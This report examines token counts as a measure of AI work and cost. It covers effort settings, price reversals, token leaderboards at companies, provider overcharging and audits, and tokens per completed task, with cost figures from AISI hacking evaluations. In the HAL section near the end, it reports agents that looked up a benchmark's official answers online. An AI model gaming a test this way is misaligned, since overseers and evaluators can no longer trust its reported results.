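DeepSeek-V3.2 used 5.1 times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 at low effort for almost the same accuracy, although the two may have solved different problems. GPT-5.2 at high effort and AceReason, a small model from Nvidia, generated nearly the same number of tokens. They would count as having done the same work under text-rate conversion, but GPT-5.2 solved more than two and a half times as many problems.

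The effort setting alone can change the count almost as much as a switch to another company's model. GPT-5.2 used 3.9 times as many tokens at high effort as at low. In *Exstill* (2026), raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to its maximum of 100 increased token use about 2.5-fold and lifted the average score on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. On the AIME 2026 problems, the typical answer grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. The time a human needs for those problems is the same at either setting, so any conversion rate between tokens and human minutes would have to change 2.5-fold between the two settings.

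Raising effort when it is already high may bring little improvement. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning made up 76.7% of the cost of GPT-5.5's answers to graduate-level science questions at high effort and 85.5% at the next level up. If other costs stayed the same, the model did about 80% more reasoning at the higher level. The study found that such increases often produced only small gains in accuracy. *Exstill* notes that open models often default to their highest setting, which may explain some of the difference between open and closed models in comparisons that use default settings.

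Du and colleagues found that larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series were more accurate than smaller ones and used fewer tokens. But *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), which adjusted token counts for the amount of work in each problem, found large differences in verbosity between models and only a weak link with size. An abstract of the same work describes ranking 15 reasoning models by correct answers per 1,000 output tokens, including tokens used in failed attempts. Among the models with poor scores, some made logical errors, some reached correct answers at great length, and a few reached their length limit before finishing.

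Some apparent differences in token use between models come only from how companies report tokens. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of how well agents look up financial data, the typical query took about 75,000 tokens with Claude models, 28,000 with OpenAI's and 9,000 with Google's. The paper attributes the gap to differences in how the companies report reasoning tokens. Nous Research ran into the same problem in 2025. Some services gave a reasoning count larger than the whole response, and Claude's count covered only a condensed version of the reasoning. Nous Research therefore relied mainly on the output tokens each provider billed for.

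### When a lower price per token costs more

These differences also change what customers pay. A model that costs a quarter as much per token as its rival costs more overall if it uses more than four times as many tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with eight leading reasoning models on nine sets of tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming. In 21.8% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, by a factor of up to 28. A revised version with twelve sets of tasks, some of them for agents, puts the share at 32%.

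In the first version, for example, Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's but cost 22% more across the nine sets, so it must have used between five and six times as many tokens. List prices are therefore a poor guide to what a model will cost to run. The totals include wrong answers, and the two models did not have to reach the same accuracy, so the comparison does not establish which was better value.

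Reversals are less common when responses are short. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes software that chooses which model handles each request in a system where models call tools. Responses averaged about 174 tokens, and the models ranked the same by actual cost per request as by list price, except that the two cheapest swapped places. Qwen-3.5-9B had the lower list price, but its requests cost 29% more than GPT-5-nano's.

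A large enough difference in price per token will usually outweigh any difference in token use. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about data, using list prices from October 2026. A task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with a model from the Chinese GLM family, a more than 150-fold difference. Output prices in the study ranged from $0.40 to $50 per million tokens, which could explain most of that difference. The comparison did not control for accuracy. With the same models and prices, having a model coordinate several agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on how the model tended to behave.

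Removing tokens can raise the cost even when the model stays the same. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens in an agent's tool results. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

### Longer responses, shorter solutions

According to Du and colleagues, Epoch AI found that responses from reasoning models grow about fivefold in length each year, and those from other models 2.2-fold. These rates are not adjusted for newer models getting more answers right. At the faster rate, an AI workforce estimated from token counts would grow from one million workers to 25 million in two years, even if the models answered no more questions.

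Over the same period, newer models have needed fewer tokens to reach a given score. Du and colleagues' results include several older models and their successors. The averages again include wrong answers.

| Older model | Newer model | Average output tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini, high effort | GPT-5.2, low effort | 21,623 → 5,003 | 37.0% → 41.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | GPT-5.2, high effort | 21,623 → 19,541 | 37.0% → 66.0% |
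| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 30,622 → 20,154 | 41.0% → 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 24,685 → 25,492 | 28.5% → 43.5% |

In the first row, where accuracy is closest to equal, GPT-5.2 did slightly better than o3-mini with under a quarter of the tokens. OpenAI released the two models less than a year apart. A customer who switched would have got a few more correct answers, but the workforce estimated by text-rate conversion would have fallen by 77%. A customer who switched to GPT-5.2 at high effort instead would have got far more correct answers with almost as many tokens as before. A better model can therefore reduce the token total steeply or barely change it, depending on the effort setting.

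The two trends are compatible because Epoch AI's figure describes how many tokens reasoning models use, while the first row of the table describes how many a model needs to reach a fixed score. Developers can use a more efficient model to save tokens or to attempt harder problems. Nous Research found that successive closed models used fewer tokens on its questions, while newer versions of DeepSeek's and Qwen's models used more. Nous suggests that the closed companies wanted to cut costs, while the open developers prioritized better reasoning.

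The cost of a correct answer has fallen too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of "cost-of-pass", the expected cost of getting one correct answer, including the cost of failed attempts. This cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23 a year on AIME 2024. The rates reflect falling prices as well as changes in token use. Forecasters adjusting old token totals for progress would need a separate rate for each kind of task.

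## What happens when token use is rewarded or billed

Token use varies between tasks, models and years even when nobody is trying to change it, and people who are paid or judged by it have a reason to try. An employee on a token leaderboard can run an agent that nobody needs to raise their count, and a company that bills for hidden reasoning earns more if it reports more reasoning tokens. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, so the link between tokens and work should weaken in both cases.

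### Ranking staff by tokens

In early 2026, several American technology companies began to treat high token use as the mark of a good employee. People called using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing". Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to generate tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

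A Meta employee built a leaderboard that tracked the token use of more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend", according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). In 30 days the total passed 60 trillion tokens, and the top user accounted for 281 billion. Munis estimates that, at $5 per million tokens, that user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. The true cost would be much lower if most of the tokens were cached input, as they often are when agents do the work.

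Sixty trillion tokens in 30 days is two trillion a day. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, that equals about 42 million people working eight hours a day, or 490 for every Meta employee.

Some of the tokens did nothing useful. Munis reports that Meta employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching the counts anyway. A count can evidently become a target without a formal reward. Neither account estimates how much of the token use was waste.

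The rankings did not last, and reports differ about why. Fortune (2026) says they ended at Meta and Amazon because employees set bots to useless tasks. But Meta told Munis that the employee had taken the leaderboard down by choice, and the notice on the page cited leaks of its data. At Amazon, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June Amazon had dropped its leaderboard and Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use. Uber had spent its 2026 AI budget in four months.

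There is little evidence on what the extra tokens produced, and much of it comes from executives. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". Bosworth gave no measurements, and his claim covers only one engineer, chosen because he was the best. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said he had seen no evidence that higher token use led to more productivity. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) describes costs rising at many workplaces without a similar rise in productivity.

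After talking to more than 50 corporate customers, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) concluded in *TokenBudgeting* that the reports about Meta and Uber were overstated, and that the trouble there came from poor incentives they did not find elsewhere. If they are right, deliberate waste is probably a small part of the world's token total, although it could still distort individual companies' figures.

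### The case for tracking tokens

Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised Amazon's ranking but told Roytburg that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. Managers can also use token counts to see who has started using a tool, without running a survey, and to help set budgets. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, gave ABC News the example of $200 per developer per month, which comes to $4 million a month at a company with 20,000 developers.

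Neither purpose requires tokens to measure work. A count near zero is good evidence that someone has not adopted the tool, but the difference between one billion tokens and ten billion is weak evidence of who achieved more.

### A company that set a target for output

One software company set its target for output instead. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged into the product. The company put no limit on tokens. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's records to follow 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

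Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise reflects changes that affected everyone at the company, so the researchers also compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain from AI, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

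The study records what the company spent on Claude Code, its main AI tool by the end, but not how many tokens it used. Between July 2025 and April 2026, that spending rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold. Some of the increase probably came from developers switching from Cursor, an older tool whose costs the figures leave out. Even so, anyone using this spending to estimate labour would have found a 20-fold increase, while the company's own measure of output had not quite doubled.

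Developers can also inflate a count of pull requests, most simply by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues looked for this but found that the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. A rush to satisfy management is also an unlikely explanation, because the gain began when each developer started using AI, and the change around the announcement was small. None of these checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

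The larger change was in how the company checked the code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, but that measure misses many defects. A merged pull request in 2026 was typically larger than one from early 2025 and had received less human scrutiny, and the company's target did not account for either change. The target was still more reliable than a token ranking would have been, probably because a pull request normally has to pass some review before it counts, while anyone can add to a token total by leaving an agent running.

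### What a provider gains from a higher count

Companies that sell tokens have a more direct interest in the count. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, model a provider's profit on a response roughly as

profit = *r* × tokens reported − *c* × tokens generated − *m*

where *r* is the price per token, *c* the cost of generating one, and *m* the cost of working out a false report. The customer sees only the number reported. Each token that a provider reports without generating it adds *r* to the profit, and *m* can be close to zero.

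A provider can overcharge even when the customer can read the whole output, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model generates "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", the provider could claim it generated "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. Making providers publish the probability of each token would expose the least plausible splits. In tests with a small model from Meta's open Llama family, a provider under that rule could still overcharge by up to 0.28%, 1.8% or 11.2%, depending on how strictly the software excluded unlikely tokens.

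Hidden reasoning gives providers much more room to inflate a bill. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens per answer token for four OpenAI models, so at least 96% of the billed output tokens were hidden. The paper describes how a provider can over-report, by claiming more tokens than the model generated, or pad, by having the model generate reasoning that does not improve the answer. A provider could do the latter with a hidden instruction to think in as many steps as possible.

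If a provider charges $30 per million tokens, another 1,000 reasoning tokens would add three cents to the bill for a reply, whether or not the model generated them. If generating tokens costs the provider $10 per million, it makes two cents of extra profit when the model generates 1,000 unnecessary tokens, and three cents when it bills for 1,000 tokens the model never generated.

Padding is also very hard to distinguish from the redundant reasoning that many models produce anyway. A provider that charges by the token can be slow to reduce that redundancy without being dishonest. But providers also have reasons to reduce it, because chips are scarce and customers who compare the total cost of a task will avoid wordy models. Nous Research found that successive closed models used fewer tokens on its questions, which suggests that these reasons sometimes outweigh the revenue from extra tokens.

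### Incentive and misconduct

Providers have a motive and an opportunity to overcharge, which is a good reason to check bills, but none of this shows that any provider has done so. Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated a dishonest provider and reported no actual case. They concede that a provider that misreported token counts would break its own terms of service and, if caught, damage its reputation. But they point out that carmakers falsified emissions data despite similar risks, and that many smaller providers have less reputation to lose.

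The closest thing to field evidence comes from a study of resellers, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared what ten resellers charged for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without hidden reasoning, with the charges implied by their published prices. The two matched for eight resellers and for the official service. The other two resellers overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%, and the researchers did not establish why.

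The comparison used the resellers' own token counts, so a bill could match even if the count was wrong. One of the eight resellers listed 365,097 output tokens for the same kinds of test prompts that used 201,060 through the official service. The extra tokens could be genuine, since answers vary in length and some resellers appeared to substitute other models.

### Auditing a count nobody can see

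*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an independent auditor to check the token count of hidden reasoning without reading the text. Providers would give the auditor coded fingerprints of the reasoning, fixed in advance so nobody can alter them later. The auditor would inspect a sample to confirm the count and judge whether the reasoning is related to the answer. In the researchers' own tests, this method caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake.

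*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead estimates how long the reasoning should have been. Such estimates are rough, because the same model can reason at very different lengths. A simple predictor tested in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* came within 25% of the true length for fewer than a third of DeepSeek-R1's responses. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) compares each response's reported length with the length expected for the same text, and adds up the evidence over many responses.

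*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits like these cannot guarantee an honest count as long as the provider supplies the evidence. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for every call, which an auditor can match one to one with the charges. Protected hardware or a cryptographic proof would then tie each count to the computation behind it. With signed receipts alone, the system ran at 94 to 107% of normal speed on five models, so at least that part looks practical. Even a perfect audit could confirm that the model generated the tokens, but not that the answer needed them.

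### Charging for something other than tokens

Changing the unit of payment removes some of these incentives and creates others. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that if a response's price is the sum of the prices of its tokens, the price must depend on the characters to prevent the provider from gaining by misreporting how the text was split into tokens. "Damascus" has eight characters however a provider divides it. They acknowledge that charging per character would still reward a wordier model.

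Outcome-based pricing charges for a result, such as a fixed fee for each customer-service case that an AI agent resolves. The seller then bears the cost of the tokens and profits by using fewer. But the contract has to define "resolved". Suppose an agent charges $1 per resolution and handles 1,000 cases, of which it solves 600. In another 150, the customer gives up and stops replying. If the contract counts those cases as resolved, the bill is $750 instead of $600. The seller could raise it further by opening two cases for a customer with two questions. It could also pass difficult cases to the buyer's staff, so the buyer would pay the same price for resolutions that took less work on average.

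Some vendors sell units they define themselves. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* lists several from 2025. Firecrawl's research service charged one credit for each web address it analysed, at $9 per 1,000 credits. This is easy to understand, but an agent that reads 40 pages when ten would do costs four times as much for the same report. Manus, which sells a general-purpose agent, offered 1,900 credits a month for $19 and described them as enough for two or three complex tasks. If the credits needed for a task rose from 600 to 900, the customer would pay 50% more at the same price per credit.

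Credits from different vendors also cannot be added together, since one credit may represent a web page and another a share of a complex task. They are even less suitable than tokens for estimating how much work AI does. Counting resolved cases comes closer to measuring that work, provided that the buyer or an independent party decides which cases count and the mix of easy and hard cases stays the same.

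## Tokens per completed task

Tokens per completed task is the total number of tokens a model uses on a set of tasks, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks it completes correctly. It combines token use and results, which are counted separately in a token total and in a contract that pays per resolved case. The measure suits tasks with a known correct outcome, such as mathematics problems with an answer key or bugs with tests that a proper fix will pass.

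Models can look the same under text-rate conversion but differ widely in tokens per completed task. GPT-5.2 at high effort and Nvidia's small AceReason model generated almost the same number of tokens on OckBench's mathematics problems, but GPT-5.2 used about 29,600 tokens per solved problem and AceReason used 77,700. Redundant reasoning worsens a model's result on this measure, whereas text-rate conversion counts it as extra work.

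### From attempts to completions

Suppose an agent retries one task until it succeeds. Each attempt uses *T* tokens on average and succeeds with probability *p*. The agent always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and is back where it started. The expected number of attempts, *N*, therefore satisfies

*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*

which gives *N* = 1/*p*, so

expected tokens per completed task = *T*/*p*

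An agent that uses 100,000 tokens an attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, or 400,000 tokens.

The derivation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. It also assumes that the agent finds out immediately, without error and without using extra tokens, whether each attempt has succeeded.

*T* has to be the average over all attempts, because failed attempts often use more tokens than successful ones. An agent stops when it reaches the goal but otherwise continues until it hits its limit. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, set a leading model two hacking challenges, and its *When Success Rates Mislead* reports the costs in dollars.

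| Challenge | Success rate | Average attempt | Average successful attempt | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Counting only the successful attempts at the network challenge gives a cost of $7.15 per success, but the actual cost is 135 times as high.

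Since *T*/*p* is an average, individual results can be far from it. At a success rate of 1.7%, an attacker needs 59 attempts on average. Half of attackers would succeed within 41 attempts, but 13% would still not have succeeded after 118.

Real attempts do not always fit the assumptions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), let models submit repeated answers within one long attempt. In one version of the test, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, allowing resubmission raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. So a model's later tries can depend on what it learned from earlier ones and on whether it was told they were wrong.

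Even the 9.3 points depend on an outside check, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any answer was right. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Outside a benchmark, checking takes tokens or somebody's time and can be wrong, so tokens per verified result is a separate unit.

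### Choosing a token budget

Raising the token budget for an attempt usually raises both *T* and *p*. Suppose an agent with a small budget uses 45,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, so it uses 150,000 tokens per completed task. With a larger budget, it uses 220,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time, or about 314,000 tokens per completed task. Tokens per completed task have more than doubled, even though the model and the tasks are the same. Someone who can retry freely would choose the small budget. The larger one makes more sense if a failed attempt does damage, for example by deleting a customer's files.

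AISI and Irregular tested how the token budget affects success on hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A constant gain per doubling has a consequence for tokens per completed task. If every attempt uses its whole budget *T* and each doubling adds *b* to the success rate, then *T*/*p* is lowest when

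*p* = *b*/ln 2 ≈ 1.44*b*

With a gain of five points per doubling, that is a success rate of about 7%. Beyond that point, doubling the budget doubles the tokens but less than doubles the successes. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If attempts used their full budgets, a success would take 40 million tokens at the lower budget and 167 million at the higher one. (The real gap would be smaller, since successful attempts stop early.)

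As expected, the measured number of tokens per success on difficult challenges fell at first as the budget grew, because very small budgets produced almost no successes. It then rose, because the extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget where this number is lowest, to avoid overestimating how many tokens a success takes.

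The budget that minimises tokens per completed task can be too small for the hardest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 3 million tokens each would use the same total but, on this evidence, would all fail, because retrying helps only if a single attempt has some chance of success.

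The benefit of a larger budget also varies greatly by type of task. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets typical of published tests with much larger ones, averaging over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
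| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems. On HealthBench, increasing the budget more than 600-fold made almost no difference.

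The same total number of tokens can produce different success rates, depending on how an operator divides it among attempts. With 5 million tokens for each question in Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt succeeded 41.7% of the time, while at least one of ten short attempts succeeded 60.6% of the time. On FrontierMath, ten short attempts did better only when the total reached 9 or 10 million tokens. With smaller totals, each short attempt ran out of tokens before it got far enough. An operator can achieve the ten-attempt success rates in practice only if someone can tell which of the ten answers is right.

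A limit on retries is another kind of budget. If every task had the same success rate, the limit would not affect tokens per completed task, because each attempt would use *T* tokens and have the same chance *p* of completing a task. Data from *FC-SWE* (2026), which tests a way of training programming agents, can be used to check this. The researchers allowed up to eleven attempts at each of 500 software tasks, stopped after the first success, and counted the tokens from every attempt, including those on tasks the agent never solved. The table shows what three versions of the agent needed to solve at least half of the tasks and at least 60%. The figures per completed task are the tokens per task divided by 0.5 or 0.6.

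| Version | Tokens per task, 50% solved | Per completed task | Tokens per task, 60% solved | Per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the extra training | 8.2 million | 16.4 million | 13.6 million | 22.6 million |
| Trained with GRPO | 4.4 million | 8.8 million | 6.3 million | 10.5 million |
| Trained with the new method | 3.2 million | 6.3 million | 5.1 million | 8.5 million |

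Going from five attempts to ten raised tokens per completed task by more than a third for the untrained version. The token counts are estimates, but a change that size is probably real. It is most likely because easy tasks drop out after an early success, leaving only hard ones for the later attempts. The success rate therefore varies across tasks, and the result depends on how a researcher averages over them.

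### Easy, hard and unsolved tasks

Two tasks might each use 100,000 tokens per attempt, with success rates of 90% and 10%. Pooling them gives an average success rate of 50%, or 200,000 tokens per completed task. Averaging their separate figures, about 111,000 tokens per completion for the easy task and 1 million for the hard one, gives about 556,000.

Both figures are correct, but they describe different situations. The pooled figure applies if the agent attempts both tasks equally often and accepts whatever it completes, so nine out of ten completions are of the easy task. The average applies if someone needs both tasks done and the agent retries each until it succeeds. *FilingLoop* (2026), a test of agents that review and correct companies' public filings, uses the pooled version, dividing the system's total cost by the number of requirements the agents met.

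Tokens per completed task has no finite value for a task that a model can never solve, since *p* is zero and the expected number of attempts is infinite. But a test can't establish that *p* is exactly zero. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberate weaknesses. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its tests, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one.

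If Sol also had twelve independent tests, its true success rate could be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level, despite its failures. Its tokens per completed task could then be anything from about 4.5 times its tokens per attempt to infinity. Irregular recommends stating how much the testers spent before they gave up, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

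Leaving unsolved tasks out of the calculation makes weak models look more efficient than they are, because the tasks they fail are mostly the hard ones, which take the most tokens. Suppose a test has five easy tasks and five hard ones. A strong model completes all ten, using 100,000 tokens on each easy task and a million on each hard one. A weak model completes the easy tasks with 150,000 tokens each, but fails the hard ones after using a million tokens on each.

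| | Strong model | Weak model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 10 | 5 |
| Total tokens | 5.5 million | 5.75 million |
| Tokens per completed task, unsolved tasks left out | 550,000 | 150,000 |
| Tokens per completed task, all tokens counted | 550,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Tokens per task on the five that both completed | 100,000 | 150,000 |

Leaving out the unsolved tasks makes the weak model look nearly four times as efficient as the strong model, although it used more tokens and completed half as many tasks. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) warns of a similar mistake in tests of token-saving tools for programming agents. A run that fails early uses few tokens, so it can look like a saving.

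Comparing models on the tasks they both solved is fairer, but it leaves out the tasks that only the better model can solve. McFadyen and colleagues compared newer and older models on six benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six and succeeded more consistently on five, but used fewer output tokens per solved task on only four. On FrontierMath, for example, newer models solved many more problems with no clear change in tokens per solved problem, so a comparison restricted to shared tasks would miss most of that progress.

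### The same ratio in dollars

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's cost-of-pass on a problem as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. This is *T*/*p* with each token multiplied by its price. It also assumes that attempts are independent, and it is infinite for a problem the model never solves.

To avoid infinite averages, the researchers add a human expert who can always solve the problem for a fee. For each problem they take the lower of the model's cost-of-pass and the expert's fee, then average over all problems. They estimate the fee from the hourly pay for the required skill and the time a problem takes. For AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, they use $20 a problem at US rates and $4.55 at Indian rates. Each model tried each problem eight times.

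| Model | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Average cost with a US expert | Average cost with an Indian expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | $0.01 | $14.01 | $3.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | $0.04 | $3.41 | $0.84 |
| o1 | 72.5% | $0.52 | $2.85 | $1.29 |
| o3-mini | 77.1% | $0.02 | $2.03 | $0.49 |

An attempt by o3-mini costs about two cents, so nearly all of its $2.03 average must be the expert's fee for problems it never solved. Failing all eight attempts at three of the competition's 30 problems would produce about that figure. If the expert is paid at Indian rates, o3-mini's average falls by three-quarters, although the model and its answers are the same. DeepSeek-R1 also overtakes o1, because failures cost less and R1's attempts are much cheaper than o1's.

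The expert baseline gives unsolved problems a finite cost, but the result depends heavily on what the expert charges. Token counts have no equivalent baseline because a human expert doesn't use tokens, so a researcher who reports tokens per completed task has to report the share of unsolved tasks separately.

Erol and colleagues tested ten models on six sets of problems. Lightweight models were the most cost-effective at simple arithmetic, while reasoning models had the lowest costs on competition mathematics despite their higher prices. Majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is used, did not lower the cost of a correct answer on any set. Asking a model to improve its own answer lowered that cost on two sets, by up to 24.9%.

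The researchers also found that random guessing can game their measure. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guesser needs an average of four attempts to get a correct answer, and each attempt is very cheap. A small Llama model guessing at random on graduate-level science questions had an average cost of $0.00021, compared with $8.07 for the best model answering normally. The guesser eventually succeeds on every question, so it never needs the expert. It is useless in practice, because only someone who already knows the answer could tell which guess was right. One remedy they suggest is to require several correct answers in a row, since a guesser would get four in a row only 0.4% of the time.

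Models can also rank differently by tokens than by dollars. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's figures for a 100-million-token hacking test, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If DeepSeek's model needed ten times as many tokens as Opus for each success, each success would still cost about one-seventh as much.

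### The same model in different software

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is probably the largest public comparison of agents' costs. For it, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, an average of roughly 115,000 tokens and $1.84 per attempt.

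More expensive models were often only slightly more accurate. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini 27%, but GPT-5 cost about five times as much, so each task it completed cost about 4.5 times as much. The researchers also identified the models that gave the best accuracy for their cost on each benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, was in this group on only one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on. When the researchers counted tokens instead of dollars, it was in the group on three.

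Higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If the extra effort uses more tokens without raising *p*, the number of tokens per completed task increases. But all the models compared were from 2025, and "high" effort for the Claude models meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens.

A newer result suggests the opposite. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on unfamiliar turn-based games that players must figure out without instructions. The testers used two harnesses. The standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

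| Effort setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

From medium effort upwards, raising the effort setting lowered the total cost under both harnesses, probably because a model that reasons more about each move wastes fewer moves. The score reflects how few moves the model needs as well as whether it finishes, so cost per percentage point is only a rough guide to cost per completed task. It ranged twelvefold, from $176 to $2,181, for one model on one benchmark. On the games that both harnesses solved at the same effort setting, the harness with OpenAI's features used 49% fewer tokens.

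*GenericAgent* (2026) shows that an agent can use fewer tokens per completed task while leaving more work unfinished. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one benchmark in their own harness and in two others. Their harness completed every task with 2.08 million tokens, and OpenClaw did the same with 2.64 million. Claude Code completed 85% of the tasks with 1.25 million, which is about 30% fewer tokens per completed task than the researchers' harness used. Switching from Claude Code to the researchers' harness to complete the other 15% would take 830,000 more tokens, or nearly four times Claude Code's average for each additional task.

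Results can also go out of date when the software or grading changes. Princeton University's *HAL* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, after the team replaced their harness with one that uses Claude Code. They also corrected some grading errors and then declared the benchmark solved. Any earlier figure for tokens per completed task on CORE-Bench partly measured the old harness and the faulty grading. On another HAL benchmark, the researchers found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the official answer online. Grading with an answer key alone would count these as correct completions.

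### From a token total to a number of tasks

A forecaster could use tokens per completed task to convert a token total into a number of completed tasks. At 150,000 tokens per completed task, a trillion tokens a day comes to 6.7 million tasks a day. With a larger budget, the same imaginary agent uses 314,000 tokens per completed task, which lowers the total to 3.2 million.

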